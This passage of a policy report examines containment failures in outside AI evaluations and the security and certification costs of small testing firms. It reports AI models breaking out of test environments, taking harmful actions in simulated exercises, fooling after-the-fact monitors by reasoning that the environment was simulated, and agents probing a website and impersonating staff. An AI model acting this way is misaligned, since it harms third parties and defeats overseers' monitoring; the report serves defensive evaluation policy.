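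- have the model try to break out first, under close human supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution
- state in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in bounds
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of bounds

Anthropic also recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if somebody leaves a connection open by mistake. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false. The practices allow exceptions for tests that need the internet, if Anthropic and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits.

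These measures address the known causes well, but they take time. Anthropic would like evaluators to probe the environment at length before starting hundreds of runs, which is hard in 48 to 72 hours. Developers that want these checks may have to give contractors longer deadlines or let them prepare before the model arrives. The list also sets no deadline for telling the developer, other customers or victims about an incident.

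Monitors may miss harmful behaviour if they accept the model's reasoning. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents, the live monitors that block actions caught the behaviour reliably. Others, which read a model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Newer models still need containment. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

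OpenAI promised in August to review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards for outside tests, and what it expects on isolation, monitoring and incident notice. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The pilot's protocols include a secure on-site environment and a process for resolving disputes. OpenAI is responsible for containment when assessors work on site. The company doesn't appear to have published technical requirements for outside cyber tests as specific as Anthropic's.

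UK AISI is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges and will no longer grant internet access there by default. It is also introducing live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Irregular has promised more manual review, an internal team dedicated to challenging its assumptions about containment, and a white paper on safe testing. It gave no date for the paper, which doesn't appear to have come out by early December.

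METR agreed to conduct an independent investigation of Anthropic's four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to staff who are allowed to share confidential information. It doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. UK AISI also planned a review by METR but was still working out the scope in August.

METR, with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, has reviewed the Hugging Face incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The review covered what the agents did and why, but did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes. It is therefore good evidence about the agents' behaviour but weak evidence about whether OpenAI's containment has improved.

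No regulator appears to have announced action against Irregular. The Record reported in August that neither the firm nor its customers had said whether they had notified regulators, and that it was unclear whether anyone had opened an investigation. The European Commission sent its questions about recent incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Record also noted that the break-ins could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws, which don't depend on who trained the model.

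Other evaluators have checked their own tests. By 31 August, an initial scan at METR had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit, but the key gave access only to public models.

Problems with outside tests continued after Irregular's repairs. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes three events in October during an alignment evaluation involving a different organisation, Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but didn't reach any private data.

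## Breach statistics and compliance surveys of small suppliers

Case reports can't give a leak rate for small testing firms, but statistics on ordinary businesses cover far more organisations and record their size. Small firms report fewer breaches than large ones, though they also have weaker defences and may detect a smaller share of their breaches.

### Breach rates by size in the UK

The most useful figures come from DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), for which the research company Ipsos questioned UK businesses and charities between August and December 2025. The series uses random sampling and includes the smallest firms, according to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), so it can estimate how common breaches are. By contrast, most industry reports start from known victims or a security company's customers.

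| Size of business | Any breach or attack in the past year | Any cyber crime in the past year | Reviews its immediate suppliers' cyber risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (1 to 9 staff) | 42% | 17% | 12% |
| Small (10 to 49) | 46% | 24% | 22% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Large (250 or more) | 69% | 48% | 48% |

"Breach or attack" is broad enough to include fraudulent emails that nobody falls for, and about half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing. Cyber crime is a narrower category, but 93% of the businesses that suffered it had suffered phishing crimes. Only 3% of all businesses reported any cyber crime other than phishing.

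The survey also misses incidents that firms didn't notice, and large firms are better equipped to notice them. About 76% of large firms have a formal plan for responding to incidents, compared with 21% of micro businesses. If large firms noticed every cyber crime, the true rates for large and small firms would be equal only if half of the small firms that were victims had noticed nothing. That seems unlikely for phishing, which someone usually sees, but it is quite possible when a thief copies a folder and does nothing else.

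The number of firms a developer hires also affects its risk. Suppose it can use one large contractor or five small ones, each with the average rate of cyber crime for its size. The large contractor has a 48% chance of at least one crime in a year. Each small firm has a 24% chance, but if their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the five is a victim is 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75%. A breach at one of the five might expose less, though, if each held only part of the material.

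The survey is much weaker evidence about damage, because its cost figures cover only the businesses' own losses. For their most disruptive breach, 95% of micro and small businesses put the cost at £4,000 or less, and 95% of medium and large ones put it at £10,000 or less. If a testing contractor lost a laptop holding a transcript about a pathogen, it might report a cost of a few hundred pounds for a replacement, which would leave out any harm to other people.

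### Third parties in Verizon's data

The figure people most often cite against suppliers comes from the telecoms company Verizon, whose *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. The report covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, and counts only those in which someone unauthorised definitely obtained data.

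"Third party" includes three quite different situations:

- An attacker exploits a flaw in a supplier's software, or plants malicious code in it, to reach the customer's own systems.
- An attacker steals the customer's data from a supplier that stores it.
- An attacker breaks into a supplier and uses its connection or login to get into the customer's systems.

A testing contractor that loses transcripts fits the second description, and one that loses an API key fits the third. The first includes flaws in products from some of the world's largest software companies. The share of breaches in which attackers got in through software flaws rose from 20% to 31% in the same period, which probably explains part of the jump in third-party involvement. Verizon doesn't report how large the third parties were, so the 48% isn't evidence that small suppliers cause more breaches than large ones.

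Verizon does analyse small firms, those with fewer than 1,000 employees, as victims. Third parties were involved in 55% of these firms' 7,152 breaches, slightly more than in the whole dataset. A small testing firm may therefore be breached through its own suppliers, as Mercor was through LiteLLM.

Small firms also made up about 96% of ransomware victims of known size, but they make up well over 99% of businesses in countries such as the UK and US. Relative to their numbers, they therefore appear among the victims less often than large firms.

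The dataset contains only organisations that had a breach, so these percentages don't measure a firm's chance of suffering one. Its contents also depend on who shares data with Verizon. The company warns that ransomware may be overrepresented because examples are easy to find, and that many breaches go unreported or undetected. This year it collected more data in bulk from large public extortion campaigns, so some of the change since last year may come from how it gathered cases.

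### How the US checks its defence suppliers

Defence contracting is the closest large comparison because its small firms hold secrets that foreign states want. Faegre Drinker's *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards* gives the official estimate that the US certification scheme affects more than 337,000 contractors and subcontractors, nearly 230,000 of them small.

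The scheme, called the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), applies to firms that handle two kinds of unclassified information on their own systems. Federal contract information is non-public information about a government contract. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is more sensitive and might include technical drawings of a weapon part.

| Level | What the firm handles | Security requirements | Who checks |
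|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic ones | The firm itself, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110, from the NIST standard SP 800-171 | The firm itself or an accredited private assessor, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | CUI that needs the most protection | Level 2 plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

Under the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), a firm can't win a contract without a current passing result at the required level. Subcontractors must also meet requirements based on the information they handle. If the main contractor needs an outside Level 2 assessment and gives controlled unclassified information to a ten-person subcontractor, the subcontractor needs one too. If the main contractor shares only federal contract information, Level 1 is enough for the subcontractor.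 AI developers could also base each subcontractor's security requirements on the information it handles.

The outside assessments were due to become widespread on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended that phase on 13 July. The Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) cited "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses, and the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also said there weren't enough assessors to meet the deadline. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), officials had to remove requirements for outside Level 2 and government Level 3 assessments from both new and existing contracts. Firms must still assess themselves and, under an older contract clause, report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

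A task force is reviewing the CMMC scheme. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that the task force received more than 1,100 responses and that over half supported the pause. The respondents were self-selected, and many had money at stake. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps.

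### Whether firms meet the rules they sign

The Pentagon introduced outside security assessments because it had reason to doubt contractors' promises. Its 2024 rule cites a 2019 audit by the department's inspector general, which found that contractors did not consistently implement the security measures already required of them. The audit is old, but it is better evidence than a questionnaire because the auditors examined the firms' systems.

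Newer readiness figures come mostly from companies that sell compliance services. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes surveys by two of them, Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Contractors had grown more confident that they complied, but their ability to prove it lagged. Both companies benefit if contractors worry about that gap, though the result is consistent with the earlier audit.

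The Cyber AB, which accredits the scheme's assessors, argues that the defence industry has already tried self-assessment and it failed. The organisation would lose much of its purpose if outside assessments ended, but the inspector general's audit supports it on this point. A developer that relies on a contractor's own security questionnaire is repeating an approach that the Pentagon found inadequate.

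### The cost for a ten-person tester

DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon estimated the cost of a Level 1 self-assessment at nearly $6,000 for a small firm and about $4,000 for a larger one. For Level 2, the Pentagon estimated about $37,000 for a small firm that assesses itself and about $105,000 for one that needs an outside assessment. Both Level 2 figures include annual confirmations over the three-year cycle. The Pentagon left out the cost of putting the security measures in place, on the grounds that contractors should have done so years ago.

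The US Small Business Administration, which advocates for small firms, estimated total costs of up to about $593,800 per certification (SBA, 2026). That figure is the top of a range, so it shouldn't be read as typical.

Suppose a ten-person testing firm spends $200,000 a year per employee on pay, benefits, offices and computing, or $2 million in total. It needs Level 2 or something similar and spreads the cost over three years. In the third row, the firm also hires a half-time security specialist for $100,000 a year.

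| What the firm pays for | Cost over three years | Cost per year | Share of annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment only | $37,000 | $12,000 | 0.6% |
| Outside assessment, with security already in place | $105,000 | $35,000 | 1.8% |
| Outside assessment and a half-time specialist | $405,000 | $135,000 | 6.8% |
| SBA's upper estimate | $593,800 | $198,000 | 9.9% |

The SBA's upper estimate is roughly the cost of employing one of the ten staff for all three years. That cost would be hard to spread evenly, because a firm has to buy equipment and write procedures before it can pass. If it all fell in the first year, it would take 30% of that year's budget.

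A well-run testing firm would probably fall in the middle rows. It has no factory machines to secure, and it may already use hardware keys and encrypted disks. But its test servers can be complicated, and it would have to document all of this for an assessor.

Large firms can bear these costs much more easily. The Pentagon estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment would cost a larger firm about $118,000, only slightly more than a small one would pay. For a 500-person consultancy that spends as much per employee as the ten-person tester, that is about 0.04% of its annual budget, compared with 1.8% for the tester.

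### Would these costs drive out small testers?

The case against strict certification is that small testers would stop doing the work and a few large firms would take over. Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said that without the pause some companies would be "forced out of the market". The announcement did not include a count of firms that had left. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey by Redspin, an assessment company, in which most respondents already had Level 2 or were still working towards it. But firms that had given up defence work would have had little reason to respond.

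Concentration would probably hurt AI testing more than it hurts defence supply. The government can buy bolts from a large manufacturer without losing much, but AI testing would lose the independence and unusual expertise that small nonprofits contribute. The largest surviving firms might also sell developers other services, which would make it harder for them to publish an unwelcome result. The faults at Irregular reached four developers because all four used it as a supplier. If too few firms met the standard, some developers could use the EU Code's exemption from outside testing.

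Developers could avoid part of the cost by hosting the tests and results themselves. An assessor would then have much less to examine at the ten-person firm, though the developer might be able to watch the firm's analysis.

Small testers could also share a secure facility. If five firms split a bill as large as the SBA's upper estimate, each would pay about $40,000 a year, or 2% of the budget in the example. A facility for five firms might cost more than that, and it would put all five firms' most hazardous findings in one place. A university or government evaluator could run it, which would at least give it full-time security staff.

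Someone other than the small supplier could pay for compliance. Defense and Munitions' *Help may be coming for businesses needing CMMC* (2025) described draft provisions in the US defence bill to help small contractors get certified. Cummings's *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (2026) reports that EDUCAUSE, the universities' technology association, asked for access to the Pentagon's compliance experts. AI developers could easily afford $135,000 a year for each small tester they use. To protect the testers' independence, they could pay into a common fund that doesn't depend on test results. If every developer accepted the same certificate, testers would also not have to answer a different questionnaire for each customer. The assessor Schellman's *CMMC RFI Response* (2026) similarly proposes funding compliance and reducing duplicate proof of it, though Schellman earns money from assessments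 and wants the scheme to continue.

The most promising reply is to match a firm's duties to what it holds. Most testers could assess themselves against a short list of requirements, and only those that store correct weapons advice or working exploits would need an outside check. The practical difficulty is sorting the material. Contractors under CMMC complained that officials marked CUI inconsistently, and AI testers would find sorting even harder because a model's outputs are unpredictable. A firm could start at the lower level and agree in advance to move any dangerous output straight to the developer or a shared facility.

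Some firms might still be unable to afford the higher level. A firm that can't pay to protect correct advice on spreading a virus shouldn't store it, however good its virologists are, but it could write the questions and judge the answers on someone else's secure system.

### How well the figures fit AI testers

Most businesses in the UK survey are firms such as shops, builders and restaurants, whereas an AI tester is more like a technology company. In the information and communication sector, 63% of businesses reported a breach or attack, compared with 43% of all businesses, but only 22% reported a cyber crime, close to the overall 19%. Technology firms may attract more attacks or be better at spotting them, and their skills may also stop more attacks from succeeding.

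AI testers also differ from other small firms in who might attack them. In Verizon's data on small firms, essentially every attacker with a known motive wanted money, and many tried large numbers of targets until they found one with a stolen password or an unpatched device. An AI tester faces those criminals as well, and ordinary precautions work fairly well against them. But a foreign intelligence service may also target it specifically. State-affiliated groups account for close to 15% of breaches by identified outside attackers across Verizon's full dataset, but hardly appear in its data on small firms. A low breach rate among small accountancy firms is therefore poor evidence of how a ten-person biosecurity nonprofit would fare against spies.

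Defence suppliers are a better match on that point, since foreign states do target them. But there are hundreds of thousands of them, enough to support a market of assessors and justify an official cost estimate. If there are only a few dozen AI testers, few firms would share the fixed costs of a special scheme, so borrowing an existing standard would be cheaper.

An assessment against a borrowed standard might also cover the wrong systems. SP 800-171 requires firms to block network traffic by default and allow only what they need, which could have prevented the break-ins during Irregular's tests. But a CMMC assessor looks mainly at systems that hold protected information or help to secure it. The network used for a hacking test on an invented company may hold none, so a firm could pass its assessment and still leave that network connected to the internet.
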